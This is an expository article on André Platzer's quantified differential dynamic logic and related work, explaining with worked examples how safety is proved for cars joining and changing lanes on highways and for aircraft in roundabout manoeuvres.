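# André Platzer on verifying distributed and multi-agent hybrid systems

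## Hybrid systems with many agents, and why checking a few is not enough

A hybrid system combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with discrete control decisions made by a computer. Cars, trains, aircraft and robots are the usual examples. The computer scientist André Platzer develops logics for proving that such systems are safe. He completed his doctorate at Oldenburg in 2008 and went straight to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in its announcement of his professorship there.

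Most examples in Platzer's early work involve a single machine. His work on many agents began with a conference paper, Platzer (2010), *Quantified differential dynamic logic for distributed hybrid systems*, which introduced a logic for any number of similar agents. The long journal version, Platzer (2012), *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, contains the full proofs. Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer (2023), *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs*, introduced a second logic, for agents that differ from one another and exchange messages. *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2024) continues that work. Both logics extend an older one for single hybrid systems, so this section covers single systems first.

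### One braking car

Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, a survey of the field, uses the running example of a car on a straight road with a stoplight ahead. The car's position x and speed v change continuously, while its acceleration a jumps whenever the controller decides to speed up or brake. Even if the car starts before the light and brakes at once, it can run the light if it is going too fast, because with brakes of strength b it travels another v²/(2b) before stopping. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 40 metres, so if only 39 metres remain, no decision by the controller can stop the car in time. The controller made its mistake earlier, when it kept accelerating because the road ahead still looked clear.

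Nobody can check the software and the physics separately. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer explained that a program that never crashes may still give the machine the wrong input, and that the physical outcome depends on that input. He also recalled a model of the European Train Control System whose parameters, such as the point at which to start braking, came more or less at random from a few simulations. With the chosen braking point, a slightly higher speed was enough to cause a collision.

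More simulations might have caught that particular error, but each one follows a single course of events from a single starting state, and there are infinitely many of both. No finite number of good runs can therefore establish that a system is safe, though a single bad run is good evidence that it is unsafe. Establishing safety requires a proof and a language exact enough to write it in.

Platzer's language for the system itself is the hybrid program, a small program with six kinds of step:

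| Step | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x := e` | x jumps to the value of e, in no time |
| Test | `?Q` | the run continues if Q is true, and otherwise no longer counts |
| Differential equation | `x' = e & Q` | x changes at rate e for any length of time, but only while Q stays true |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | either α or β runs |
| Sequence | `α; β` | α runs, then β |
| Repetition | `α*` | α runs any number of times, possibly zero |

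The language leaves choices and durations open on purpose. Nobody knows in advance what a driver will do or for how long, so a safety proof has to cover every possibility. Here is the car:

```
( ((?χ; a := A) ∪ a := −b);  t := 0;
  x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε )*
```

In each round the controller either accelerates at rate A, if the test χ succeeds, or brakes at rate b. The car then moves for at most ε seconds, measured by the clock t, before the controller runs again. Without some bound on the reaction time, such a system is rarely safe. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps the car from rolling backwards when it brakes.

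Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic for statements about these programs. Its central device is the box formula [α]φ, which means that φ holds in every state that program α can reach. Since repetitions and differential equations may stop at any moment, "every state" includes the ones in the middle of the drive as well as those at the end of it. If *car* stands for the program above and m for the position of the light, the safety claim is:

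```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →  [car] x ≤ m
```

In words, if the car is slow enough to stop before the light and its brakes work, it will never pass the light, however often it accelerates or brakes under this controller.

This is hard to prove because the rounds can repeat any number of times, so one cannot check each number of rounds separately. The proof instead uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. In dL, if φ → [α]φ is provable for a single round α, then φ holds after any number of rounds from a start where φ is true. The goal x ≤ m cannot serve as the invariant, because a car just before the light at high speed satisfies it now and violates it a moment later. The stronger condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) works, and it implies x ≤ m because v² is never negative.

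To see that every round preserves it, look at the slack, 2b(m − x) − v². While the car brakes, the distance term and the speed term shrink at exactly the same rate, so the slack stays constant. While it accelerates, the slack falls, and over a full reaction time ε it falls by (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv). The test χ must therefore allow acceleration only when

```
2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)
```

(The survey prints x − m here instead of m − x, which is surely a slip, because a moving car before the light could then never accelerate.) For the car at 20 metres per second, with A = 2 and a reaction time of half a second, the condition requires at least 54.35 metres. Between 40 and 54.35 metres from the light, the car could still stop, but it has to start braking now.

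A dL proof carries out this reasoning in small mechanical steps. One axiom splits a choice into two claims, another turns a sequence into a box inside a box, and a third replaces a differential equation with its solution at every time t ≥ 0, where a solution is available. This leaves arithmetic on real numbers, for which a decision procedure exists. The steps are also useful when a claim is false. When Platzer applies them to the claim that braking always suffices, the remaining arithmetic is exactly the missing assumption, v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

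### What more cars add

Many agents on the road form a distributed hybrid system, in which several hybrid systems interact through communication or physical contact and their number may change. When the road is slippery, for instance, each car might send the car behind it a message to keep a larger distance. Messages are discrete events, even over a fast wireless channel, but they change how the cars move afterward.

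The links between agents can also change. For example, each car may keep a record of which car is following it. If the follower takes an exit, the record has to change to the car behind the follower, and later requests about distance go to that car instead. Links can also be physical. In one example from Platzer's 2012 journal paper, a car comes into bumper-to-bumper contact with the one in front, so that its acceleration pushes both. This contact adds a term to the front car's differential equation.

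Cars also enter and leave the road. A car coming down an on-ramp adds a position, speed and acceleration that the existing controllers were not designed to handle, and this alone can make a collision-free road unsafe. A safety analysis therefore has to include both the positions that determine whether cars collide, which are missing from a model that treats cars purely as computers exchanging messages, and the arrival of new cars, which is missing from a model of how a fixed set of cars moves.

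The hybrid programs of dL are of the second kind because their variables must be listed in advance. The car above has the variables x, v and a. A second car needs the variables y, w and c, the equations y' = w and w' = c, and a second controller. A third car needs three more variables. One can add any number of cars this way, but one has to know that number before writing the program. A hybrid program cannot describe an unspecified number of cars, let alone add variables while it runs.

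Platzer points out that most verification methods for hybrid systems scale exponentially, or worse, in the number of participants, so limiting the model to a road's capacity of, say, a hundred cars does not make verification practical. A hundred cars have 300 variables and 4,950 pairs that must not collide. If each car chooses only between accelerating and braking, one round of control has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, about 10³⁰. Even a completed proof for a hundred cars would not cover a system with 101.

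Propositional logic can express that cars 1, 2, and 3 are safe, but expressing that all cars are safe requires the quantifiers of first-order logic. Platzer addresses the same gap in hybrid systems by putting the quantifier inside the program, so that a single step moves every car i, each with its own position x(i).

### Five cars and one lane change

One possible alternative to a new logic is to verify only small groups of cars. A driver reacts mainly to the cars nearby, so if no more than, say, four cars are ever close to one another, it may be enough to verify every possible arrangement of four. The older methods can in principle handle this because a group of four has a fixed number of variables.

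Platzer calls arguments of this sort treacherous and gives a counterexample with five cars. Cars 1, 2, 3 and 4 drive in one lane, and car n is about to move into the gap between 2 and 3. The manoeuvres in his example make sense if car 1 is at the back and car 4 at the front. Suppose someone has verified that two overlapping groups, {1, 2, n, 3} and {2, n, 3, 4}, are each safe.

The first group has no car 4, so the road ahead of car 3 is free. Car 3 can speed up to make room for car n to change lanes, while car 2 keeps its speed because car 1 is close behind. The second group has no car 1, so the road behind car 2 is free. Car 2 can slow down to make room for car n, while car 3 keeps its speed because car 4 is close ahead. Each plan is sound for the four cars it covers.

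| Car | Plan for {1, 2, n, 3} | Plan for {2, n, 3, 4} | What the full lane permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | keep speed | slow down | keep speed, or car 1 hits it |
| 3 | speed up | keep speed | keep speed, or it hits car 4 |
| n | change lanes | change lanes | stay out |

With all five cars on the road, car 2 cannot slow down and car 3 cannot speed up. Both keep their speed, so the gap never opens. Car n moves over, as it does in both plans, and collides with them. The crash happens among the three cars that the two groups share, but neither check finds it because each group leaves out the one car whose presence would cause it.

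Checking larger groups does not solve this problem, because the same conflict arises. In a longer row of tightly spaced cars, a group with every car except the front one can open the gap by moving its cars ahead of the gap forward, and a group with every car except the last one can open it by moving its cars behind the gap back.

The example shows that a road can be unsafe even when every small group on it is safe. It doesn't show that reasoning about small groups is hopeless, because it describes a possible controller rather than a real one, and the crash depends on two plans for the same lane change that nobody has reconciled. A controller that gave a single plan for the whole merge would avoid this crash. For some controllers, the safety of every small group may well imply the safety of the road, but that needs its own proof, in a language that can state claims about the whole road. Platzer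 makes the related complaint that such shortcuts depend on the particular case and rest on arguments from outside the proof system, which no theorem prover can check.

### What existed before 2010

People had long seen the need for such a language. SHIFT, from 1996, and R-Charon, from 2006, are modelling languages for hybrid systems whose structure changes as they run. According to the 2012 journal paper, the SHIFT project focused on simulation and compilation, while the R-Charon project focused on semantics, giving its models an exact mathematical meaning. Neither provided a way to verify models. Simulation with random sampling was also available, but random runs are not guaranteed to cover the dangerous cases.

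A second group of researchers started from process calculi, which are small formal languages for programs that run side by side and communicate. Zhou and colleagues gave a semantics to a hybrid version of one such calculus, CSP. Rounds did the same for a hybrid π-calculus, but its processes only interact with a continuously changing environment and cannot move continuously themselves, which makes it poorly suited to modeling cars. Another calculus, χ, did connect to verification tools, but only for small fragments with a fixed number of dimensions and restricted motion. Platzer reports that earlier analyses of applications covered how cars handle discrete messages, or how two aircraft avoid collisions, and that the arrival of new participants remained unsolved.

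Platzer does not find this surprising. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can settle every instance of it, and his paper shows that distributed hybrid systems are undecidable for three reasons, each sufficient on its own: their discrete steps, their continuous motion, and their changing structure and size.

On this basis Platzer claims that his approach is the first for formally verifying distributed hybrid systems, in one place adding "to the best of our knowledge". Whether that is right probably depends on what one counts as such an approach. The bibliography of *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* lists SPHIN, a 2005 tool by Song, Compton and Rounds whose title describes it as a model checker for reconfigurable hybrid systems, but the 2012 account of earlier work does not discuss it. A model checker searches a system's possible states automatically, which differs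 from a logic with proof rules for an unlimited number of agents. Still, SPHIN suggests that there had been earlier attempts at verification in the field.

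## Cars joining a road: quantified differential dynamic logic

Quantified differential dynamic logic, or QdL, replaces the fixed variables of dL with functions. Instead of one position x there is x(i), the position of car i, and likewise v(i) and a(i) for its speed and acceleration. The index i ranges over a sort, meaning a kind of object. Platzer writes C for the sort of cars, and a model can have other sorts for lanes, traffic lights or aircraft. Tests, choices, sequences and repetitions work as in dL, while assignments and differential equations can now carry a quantifier:

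```
∀i:C  a(i) := a(i) + 1
∀i:C  (x(i)' = v(i), v(i)' = a(i))
```

The upper line is a quantified assignment, which raises every car's acceleration by 1 at the same instant. The lower line is a quantified differential equation, which moves all cars at once, each from its own position and at its own speed. On a road with three cars, it has the same effect as six ordinary differential equations, but it can be written without knowing the number of cars.

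The cars share one line of program, but they can act differently because the right-hand side can contain a condition. With the assignment `∀i:C a(i) := if ∀j:C far(i,j) then A else −b`, each car accelerates if all the others are far enough away and brakes otherwise.

In QdL, a car communicates by changing a variable that another car reads, as there is no separate operation for sending a message. Let f(i) be the car behind car i, and s(i) the distance that car i tries to keep from the car ahead. The assignment `∀i:C s(f(i)) := s(f(i)) + 10` then increases the distance every follower tries to keep by ten metres. To model a delay, one adds a differential equation that lets time pass before the assignment.

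The function f records which car follows which, so relinking cars is also an assignment. If f(7) = 8 and f(8) = 9 and car 8 takes an exit, car 7 runs `f(i) := f(f(i))` with i = 7, which sets f(7) to 9.

Indices complicate the proof rule for assignments. After `a(j) := −b`, the value of a(k) is −b if j and k are the same car, and otherwise it is unchanged. Which case applies may depend on the state, for instance when k is "the car behind car 7". The rule therefore produces an if-then-else formula, and the proof has to handle both cases. If the assignment covers every car, it always includes k, so the proof needs no case split.

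### Switching a car on

One might expect a new car to enlarge the set C. The meaning of "all cars" would then shift while the program runs, and it would be unclear what a variable for a car that does not exist yet refers to. Platzer avoids this by putting infinitely many possible cars into C from the beginning. Each has an existence flag, here written E(i), which is 1 if the car is on the road and 0 if it is not. Creating a car is then an ordinary program:

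```
n := new C    stands for    (∀j:C n := j);  ?(E(n) = 0);  E(n) := 1
```

The first step sets n to an arbitrary car, because it assigns every j to the same variable and any one of those assignments may take effect. The test discards the runs in which that car is already on the road, and the last assignment sets its flag to 1. Setting the flag back to 0 removes a car.

The notation ∀i:C! restricts a quantifier to the cars that are present. Multiplying by E(i) is enough to restrict a differential equation in the same way. In x(i)' = E(i)·v(i), E(i) is zero for an absent car, so the car does not move.

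### When every car brakes

Braking is the most cautious thing a driver can do, so one might guess that cars at different positions never collide if they all brake equally hard. In QdL the guess reads:

```
∀i≠j x(i) ≠ x(j)  →  [∀i (x(i)' = v(i), v(i)' = −b)] ∀j≠k x(j) ≠ x(k)
```

Requiring the cars to have different positions is enough to rule out collisions here, because the box formula covers every moment of the drive and one car cannot pass through another without their positions coinciding at some moment.

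The proof attempt begins by replacing the differential equation with its solution, which one obtains by solving the equation for a single car and adding the index. After t seconds car i is at x(i) + v(i)t − (b/2)t². For two cars j and k, the claim becomes

```
x(j) + v(j)t − (b/2)t²  ≠  x(k) + v(k)t − (b/2)t²     for all t ≥ 0
```

and the braking terms cancel. The decision procedure for real arithmetic does not accept functions such as x(j), so the calculus puts plain variables X, Y, V and W in place of x(j), x(k), v(j) and v(k). The procedure then returns

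```
(X ≤ Y ∧ V ≤ W)  ∨  (X ≥ Y ∧ V ≥ W)
```

which means that the car ahead must not be slower. Nothing in the assumption guarantees this, so the proof fails, and it should, because the guess is wrong. Take a car at 20 metres per second, 10 metres behind one at 15, and let both brake at 5 metres per second squared. The gap closes at a steady 5 metres per second and they crash after 2 seconds, while still moving forward at 10 and 5.

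Platzer turns the missing condition into a compatibility condition for any two different cars. He adds a clause on acceleration, which equal braking had made unnecessary:

```
M(i,j):   x(i) < x(j)  and  v(i) ≤ v(j)  and  a(i) ≤ a(j),
          or the same with i and j exchanged
```

M contains no minimum distance because the equations keep applying −b after a car has stopped, so the car starts rolling backwards. If the car ahead is slower, the two cars eventually collide in the model, however large the gap between them. For example, the same two cars starting a kilometre apart collide after 200 seconds, with the rear car reversing at 980 metres per second and the front car at 985.

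### Proving a growing road safe

The condition M is crude, but it keeps the arithmetic short in the main example, where new cars keep arriving:

```
∀i,j:C! M(i,j)  →
  [( n := new C;  ?∀i:C! M(i,n);  ∀i:C! (x(i)'' = a(i)) )*]
  ∀i≠j:C! x(i) ≠ x(j)
```

Here x(i)'' = a(i) is short for the pair of equations used above. In each round, a car n appears, a test compares it with every car on the road, and then all the cars, including n, drive for any length of time. The rounds can repeat any number of times, so the number of cars has no limit.

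Platzer's proof begins with the loop, using "M holds for all pairs of existing cars" as the invariant. The invariant holds at the start by assumption, and it implies the goal because M places car i either strictly behind car j or strictly ahead of it. Platzer then has to show that one round of the loop preserves the invariant.

The round begins by creating n. In the proof, we take an arbitrary car whose flag is 0 and switch the flag to 1, knowing nothing about the car's position, speed or acceleration. The entry test follows. Runs that fail a test do not count, so we may assume that the test succeeded, which gives M(i,n) for every car i on the road.

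Next, the proof replaces the differential equation with its solution. After t seconds, car i is at x(i) + v(i)t + (a(i)/2)t² and has speed v(i) + a(i)t. A derived rule extends this motion to the new car n, which has just entered the range of the quantifier. Another derived rule splits the invariant into M(i,j), for pairs of cars already on the road, and M(i,n), for pairs that include the new car.

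Both claims are now arithmetic. If car i is behind car j, the gap between them after t seconds is

```
(x(j) − x(i))  +  (v(j) − v(i))·t  +  (a(j) − a(i))·t²/2
```

Under M, the initial gap is positive and the other two terms are at least zero, so the gap stays positive. The difference in speed cannot become negative either, and the accelerations do not change, so M still holds when the round ends. The calculation for a pair that includes the newcomer is the same, except that M(i,n) comes from the entry test instead of the previous round. Since i and j stand for any two cars, these two calculations cover every pair.

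The argument depends heavily on the entry test. Platzer writes in the 2010 paper that its purpose is to let a new car appear but not "drop right out of the sky" in front of a fast one, but the test is much stricter than that. A car that joins between one doing 20 metres per second and one ahead doing 22 must arrive at a speed between 20 and 22, with an acceleration between theirs as well. If both neighbours are doing 20, it must match their speed exactly. The program does not make a driver on the ramp do this. The model leaves out the runs in which the newcomer is incompatible, so on a real road the driver, or perhaps a ramp signal, has to prevent them.

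The loop also contains no controller, so each car keeps the acceleration it arrived with. The cars never get closer to one another. The formula is therefore a poor model of traffic, though it is a good test of whether the logic can handle arrivals.

### Cars that stop instead of reversing

A second model in the 2012 journal paper adds a controller and requires v(i) ≥ 0, so that no car can reverse. Distance now helps. For a car i behind a car j, the compatibility condition becomes

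```
v(i)² < v(j)² + 2b(x(j) − x(i))
```

with both speeds at least zero. Dividing by 2b shows what it means: x(i) + v(i)²/(2b) must be less than x(j) + v(j)²/(2b), so if both cars brake, the rear car comes to rest before it reaches the place where the front car does. At 20 and 15 metres per second, with braking of 5, the cars need 40 and 22.5 metres to stop, so the gap has to exceed 17.5 metres. A gap of 18 metres satisfies the condition, and the rear car stops half a metre behind the other. A gap of 10 metres does not satisfy it, and the cars crash as before.

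The claim to prove, with this new M, is:

```
∀i,j:C! M(i,j)  →  [(enter; control; drive)*] ∀i≠j:C! x(i) ≠ x(j)
```

Here *enter* creates a car and applies the entry test, as before. The step *control* is the if-then-else assignment from the start of this section, applied to the cars on the road. In *drive*, all of them move for at most ε seconds, the reaction time, and no speed may fall below zero. A car may accelerate only if, for every car j ahead of it,

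```
x(j) − x(i)  >  (v(i)² − v(j)²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv(i))
```

This is the same test as for the car at the stoplight, with the stopping point of the car ahead in place of the light. For the same two cars, with A = 2 and a reaction time of half a second, the rear car may accelerate if the gap is larger than 31.85 metres and has to brake if it is between 17.5 and 31.85 metres. Platzer reports that the proof has the same structure as the one above, but with harder arithmetic.

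In this program, the leading car always accelerates because no car is ahead of it. The runs therefore don't include a leader that suddenly brakes, although the compatibility condition looks strong enough for that case too. A stationary car with no room to accelerate gets the acceleration −b, but it may not reverse. Since all cars share one differential equation, no time can then pass for any car on the road. Another controller in the same paper avoids this by giving such a car acceleration 0. All cars in this model also brake equally hard, an assumption that the later proof for a multi-lane highway drops.

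### What the rules can prove

Both formulas have proofs, but Platzer proves that no QdL proof system whose rules a computer can apply mechanically is both sound (it proves only true formulas) and complete (it proves all of them). Arithmetic on the real numbers has a decision procedure, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, no sound mechanical proof system proves all truths of arithmetic on the natural numbers. The same limit applies to any logic that, like QdL, can define the natural numbers with addition and multiplication.

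QdL can define them in three independent ways. The definitions use the diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ, which means that program α can reach a state where φ holds.

- With discrete steps alone, n is a natural number if ⟨x := 0; (x := x + 1)*⟩ x = n, that is, if counting up from 0 can reach it.
- With continuous motion alone, the equations s' = c and c' = −s, started at s = 0 and c = 1, make s follow a sine curve. A clock reads 0, π, 2π and so on when s is zero, and these times serve as a copy of the natural numbers.
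- With changing structure alone, a number is a chain of linked objects. The number 3 is an object from which three links lead to a fixed object that stands for zero. To add two numbers, a program creates a new chain with as many links as both have together, and to multiply, it repeats the addition.

Platzer proves that QdL is complete relative to quantified differential equations. If an oracle supplied every true formula whose only programs are quantified differential equations, the rules of QdL would prove every other true QdL formula. This extends an earlier theorem for dL from *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems* (Platzer 2008). *Logical Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer 2012) also describes a completeness result relative to discrete systems, for single hybrid systems.

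For ordinary programs, the usual oracle answers questions about the data, such as integer arithmetic. Such an oracle cannot work for QdL, because a computer can already list all truths about QdL's data, which are real numbers and objects. If QdL were complete relative to those truths, it would be complete without an oracle, which the incompleteness theorem rules out.

The hard part of the proof is loops. A true claim about a loop is provable only if the logic can express a strong enough invariant. The invariant "every state that further rounds can reach from here satisfies the goal" always works, but it has to be written without mentioning the loop. This can be done using finite sequences of states in which each state follows from the previous one by a single round. The logic has no quantifiers over sequences of states, so Platzer codes a whole sequence as one real number.

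Two real numbers can be packed into one because real numbers have infinitely many digits. Alternating the digits of 0.123… and 0.456…, for example, gives 0.142536…, from which both can be recovered. No single differential equation can define such a code, because solutions are differentiable and no differentiable function maps the line onto the plane. The definition therefore has to combine several equations and quantifiers.

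A state in dL is a fixed list of numbers, but a state in QdL contains entire functions, including one that gives a position for each of the infinitely many cars in C. One can describe such a state by listing only what has changed since the start of the run, with entries like "the position of car 7 is now 52". This list is finite because a run has finitely many steps and each step changes only the values of existing cars, of which there are finitely many at any time. C itself must still be infinite so that there is always an unused car to create.

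The completeness theorem establishes that QdL needs no further rules for loops, links or new cars. Any remaining gap in what it can prove comes from quantified differential equations. The theorem does not provide an algorithm for deciding whether a road is safe. Nobody can build the oracle it relies on, since differential equations can define the sine curve and, through it, the natural numbers. The invariant from the proof is little help in practice because it only restates the original claim in coded form. People still have to find useful invariants such as M, sometimes with the help of a failed proof.

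Partial progress on those equations is also useful because, as Platzer notes in the 2010 paper, the calculus extends any approximation of the oracle to the full logic. The rule used in this section is one such approximation, and it requires the equations to have a solution that real arithmetic can express. The equations for cars with constant acceleration have one, but those for aircraft flying in circles don't and need a different rule, quantified differential invariants.

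## A multi-lane highway and aircraft: the logic applied

Adaptive cruise control sets a car's speed according to the distance to the car ahead. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) used QdL to show that such a system can keep a whole highway free of collisions, even while cars join, exit and change lanes. They built up to this result in four stages: two cars, one lane with n cars, one lane that cars can enter and leave, and any number of lanes.

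### Two cars

In the road model with stopping cars described above, all cars brake equally hard and the leading car always accelerates. Loos and colleagues drop both restrictions. Every car can brake at strength b, no car can brake harder than B, and the leader may choose any acceleration from −B to A. The follower therefore has to prepare for a leader that brakes at B while its own brakes only reach b. A follower f is safely behind a leader l if neither car is reversing and

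```
x(f) < x(l)   and   x(f) + v(f)²/(2b)  <  x(l) + v(l)²/(2B)
```

In other words, the farthest point where the follower might stop is behind the nearest point where the leader might stop. This is the invariant of the proof.

To accelerate, the follower needs more room, because it may not learn about an emergency stop until ε seconds later. The test for free acceleration, Safe_ε, is:

```
x(f) + v(f)²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv(f))  <  x(l) + v(l)²/(2B)
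```

The added term is the distance the follower covers in ε seconds at full acceleration, plus the extra braking distance for the speed it gains.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5, B = 8 and a reaction time of half a second. The follower may need 90 metres to stop and the leader only 56.25, so the invariant requires a gap of more than 33.75 metres. The added term is 21.35 metres, so the follower may accelerate freely only if the gap is more than 55.1 metres.

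| Gap | Accelerations the follower may choose |
|---|---|
| more than 55.1 m | anything from −8 to 2 |
| between 33.75 and 55.1 m | braking only, from −8 to −5 |
| 33.75 m or less | the invariant has already failed |

A gap of 56 metres is just enough to prevent a collision in the worst case. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerates for half a second, covering 15.25 metres and reaching 31 metres per second. The follower then brakes at 5 m/s² and travels another 96.1 metres before stopping 0.9 metres behind the leader.

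Most of the required gap comes from the difference in braking. If both cars brake at exactly 5, any gap satisfies the invariant, and free acceleration requires a gap of only 21.35 metres.

A stopped car may also choose acceleration 0. Loos and colleagues proved that a follower that starts safely behind the leader stays safely behind it, and checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

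### From two cars to a highway

In the second stage, n cars drive in one lane in a fixed order. Each car i applies the two-car rules to L(i), the car directly ahead of it, and a stationary car marks the end of the lane.

Loos and colleagues prove that each car stays safely behind all the cars ahead of it. Proving this only for the car directly ahead is not enough. When the first car in a platoon, a row of cars that follow one another closely, brakes, the second reacts to the first, the third to the second, and so on. In some models the reaction delays add up until a car further back crashes.

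The delays cannot add up in their model because each car already leaves room for an emergency stop by its leader. Safe distances also carry over from one pair of cars to the next. If car 3 follows car 2 and car 2 follows car 1, then

```
x(3) + v(3)²/(2b)  <  x(2) + v(2)²/(2B)  ≤  x(2) + v(2)²/(2b)  <  x(1) + v(1)²/(2B)
```

The middle step holds because B is at least b. Car 3 is therefore also safely behind car 1, and the same reasoning extends to the rest of the lane.

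The proof for the lane has two independent parts. One covers all the control and motion by applying the two-car result to car i and its leader. The other covers only the order of the cars. A manufacturer with a different controller would have to redo only the two-car proof.

The third stage uses existence flags to let cars appear and disappear at the start of each control round. A car may enter only if it is safely behind the car ahead and the car behind is safely behind it. For cars at 30 metres per second with the brakes from the example, the newcomer needs more than 33.75 metres on each side, so the gap must be longer than 67.5 metres.

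A car can leave the lane without such a test. The car behind gets a new leader, but by the chain argument it was already safely behind that car. Since arrivals and departures both preserve the safe distances, the proof for a lane with a fixed set of cars applies to the driving in between. A round can take zero time, so the proof also covers several cars entering or leaving at the same moment.

This entry test also rules out the crash from the five-car example, in which two groups had incompatible plans for opening a gap, because a car may only move into a gap that already exists and no other car has to make room for it.

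In the fourth stage, each car has a separate existence flag for every lane. A car that changes lanes first appears in the new lane, counts in both lanes while it is crossing the line, and then disappears from the old one. For any single lane, a lane change is therefore an arrival or a departure, which the third stage already covers. The final theorem is that if every car starts safely behind its leader in each lane, every car stays safely behind all the cars ahead of it in each lane.

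### What the highway proof covers and assumes

The program defines a permitted range of accelerations rather than prescribing a particular one, so the proof covers every controller that stays within that range. Braking is always permitted, so a driver can override the system in an emergency. In the simulation on the project's website, Symbolaris' *Adaptive Cruise Control*, cars switch between hard acceleration and hard braking, which would be unpleasant for passengers, but the same proof covers a gentler controller. The simulated cars also tend to form platoons without being programmed to, and this needs no additional proof.

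The theorem depends on several assumptions about the road and the equipment:

- Every car receives an update within ε seconds, and all cars receive their updates at the same time.
- Each car knows which car is directly ahead of it.
- Sensors report positions and speeds exactly.
- Lanes are straight, and the model leaves out the sideways movement of a car that changes lanes.
- A chosen acceleration takes effect immediately.

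The model also represents cars as points without length, but this is easy to fix by adding the length to the follower's position. The assumption about updates is harder to defend if the updates arrive by radio, because no wireless system can guarantee that a message ever gets through.

In *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (2013), Loos, Witmer and colleagues replaced that assumption with a timeout T for two cars with equal brakes. If no message arrives within T seconds, the driver takes over. Until then, the follower applies the largest acceleration that would still be safe if the leader had been braking at full power since the last message. They proved in KeYmaera that the cars do not collide under this controller, and showed by hand that any larger acceleration could lead to a collision.

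A shorter timeout lets the follower accelerate more but hands control to the driver more often. To find the best compromise, Loos and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of the range from −B to A that the controller can safely use, multiplied by the probability that a message arrives in time. They averaged it over distances of up to 200 metres and speeds of 45 to 75 miles per hour, with A = 2, B = 10 and ten broadcasts a second. In their radio model, a single broadcast gets through about 96 per cent of the time at 50 metres, 42 per cent at 100 metres and almost never at 200. Efficiency peaks at 0.709, with a timeout of 3.2 seconds.

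That figure is not a recommendation for real cars. If two cars have equal brakes and both travel at 30 metres per second, the follower needs a gap of at least 30T metres to hold its speed. That is 96 metres for a timeout of 3.2 seconds and 15 metres for half a second, but one purpose of communication between cars is to let them drive closer together. The result probably depends heavily on the average, which weights distances of 30 and 150 metres equally. Loos and colleagues suggest using more realistic distributions and a timeout that depends on the distance.

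The handover model is also optimistic because it includes no time for the driver to react. When the timeout expires, full braking is still enough to prevent a crash if it begins immediately. The later logic for communicating programs instead treats lost messages as part of the program.

### What a computer has checked

Loos, Platzer and Nistor call their highway one of the most complicated systems of its kind that anyone has "fully verified formally", but KeYmaera checked only the two-car stage. Renshaw, Loos and Platzer explain in *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2011) that the step from two cars to a highway was proved by hand. They built a new prover, KeYmaeraD, to do such proofs by machine.

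As in the QdL proofs above, KeYmaeraD works through the program first and leaves the arithmetic for last. The arithmetic is the bottleneck because its running time can grow doubly exponentially. Unnecessary assumptions can make it more than a thousand times slower, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are unnecessary. KeYmaeraD therefore lets the user try several versions of a proof step in parallel, for example one with all the assumptions and one with only a few. As soon as one version succeeds, the prover drops the others. The "distributed" in the paper's title refers to the prover's ability to spread this work over several processors or computers.

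Renshaw and colleagues used KeYmaeraD to produce the first machine-checked proof for a lane with any number of cars that enter and leave. A script of about 400 lines guides the proof, which takes 40 seconds on a laptop, or 33 seconds when two processes share the arithmetic. The model is simpler than the one in the highway study. Each car knows the position and speed of every other car in the lane, all cars have the same braking power, and a moving car can only brake or accelerate at full strength. The machine-checked proof therefore covers far fewer controllers than the paper proof, and it covers only one lane.

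The published version of the paper also contained a mistake that shows why machine checking is useful. Its rule for loops let a proof assume that facts about the start of a run still held in every later round. This rule could "prove" that a counter that starts at zero and rises every round never exceeds one. A 2012 erratum corrected the rule. The prover had always used the correct version, so its result still holds.

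### Aircraft in a roundabout

The solutions for turning aircraft contain sines and cosines, which the decision procedure for real arithmetic cannot handle. *Quantified Differential Invariants* (Platzer, 2011) introduced a rule that needs no solution. To show that a condition stays true, one uses the differential equations to calculate how fast its two sides change, and checks that the change can never make it false.

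Platzer's example is a roundabout manoeuvre for aircraft that get too close. Let aircraft i have position (x₁(i), x₂(i)) and velocity (d₁(i), d₂(i)). While it turns at rate ω, its equations are:

```
x₁(i)' = d₁(i),   x₂(i)' = d₂(i),   d₁(i)' = −ω·d₂(i),   d₂(i)' = ω·d₁(i)
```

The condition to preserve is that any two aircraft are at least a distance p apart, usually five miles. This doesn't hold for arbitrary turning flight, since two aircraft can turn towards each other. In the roundabout, however, all aircraft circle the same centre at the same rate. If Δ stands for the difference between aircraft i and j, this means that Δd₁ = −ω·Δx₂ and Δd₂ = ω·Δx₁. The square of their distance then changes at the rate

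```
2·Δx₁·Δd₁ + 2·Δx₂·Δd₂  =  −2ω·Δx₁·Δx₂ + 2ω·Δx₂·Δx₁  =  0
```

so the distance stays constant, as it does between two points on a turning wheel. Platzer uses the same rule to show that the relation between velocities and positions persists. As with the cars, this covers any number of aircraft.

Outside the roundabout, aircraft may fly freely as long as they all stay at least p apart. New aircraft may join if they appear at least p away from all the others. Platzer shows that no two aircraft ever come closer than p, but acknowledges that the example assumes perfect communication, synchronised action and an overly simple entry procedure. On entry, every aircraft instantly takes the direction and speed that its place in the circle requires. An aircraft twice as far from the centre has to fly twice as fast, which a real aircraft may be unable to do.

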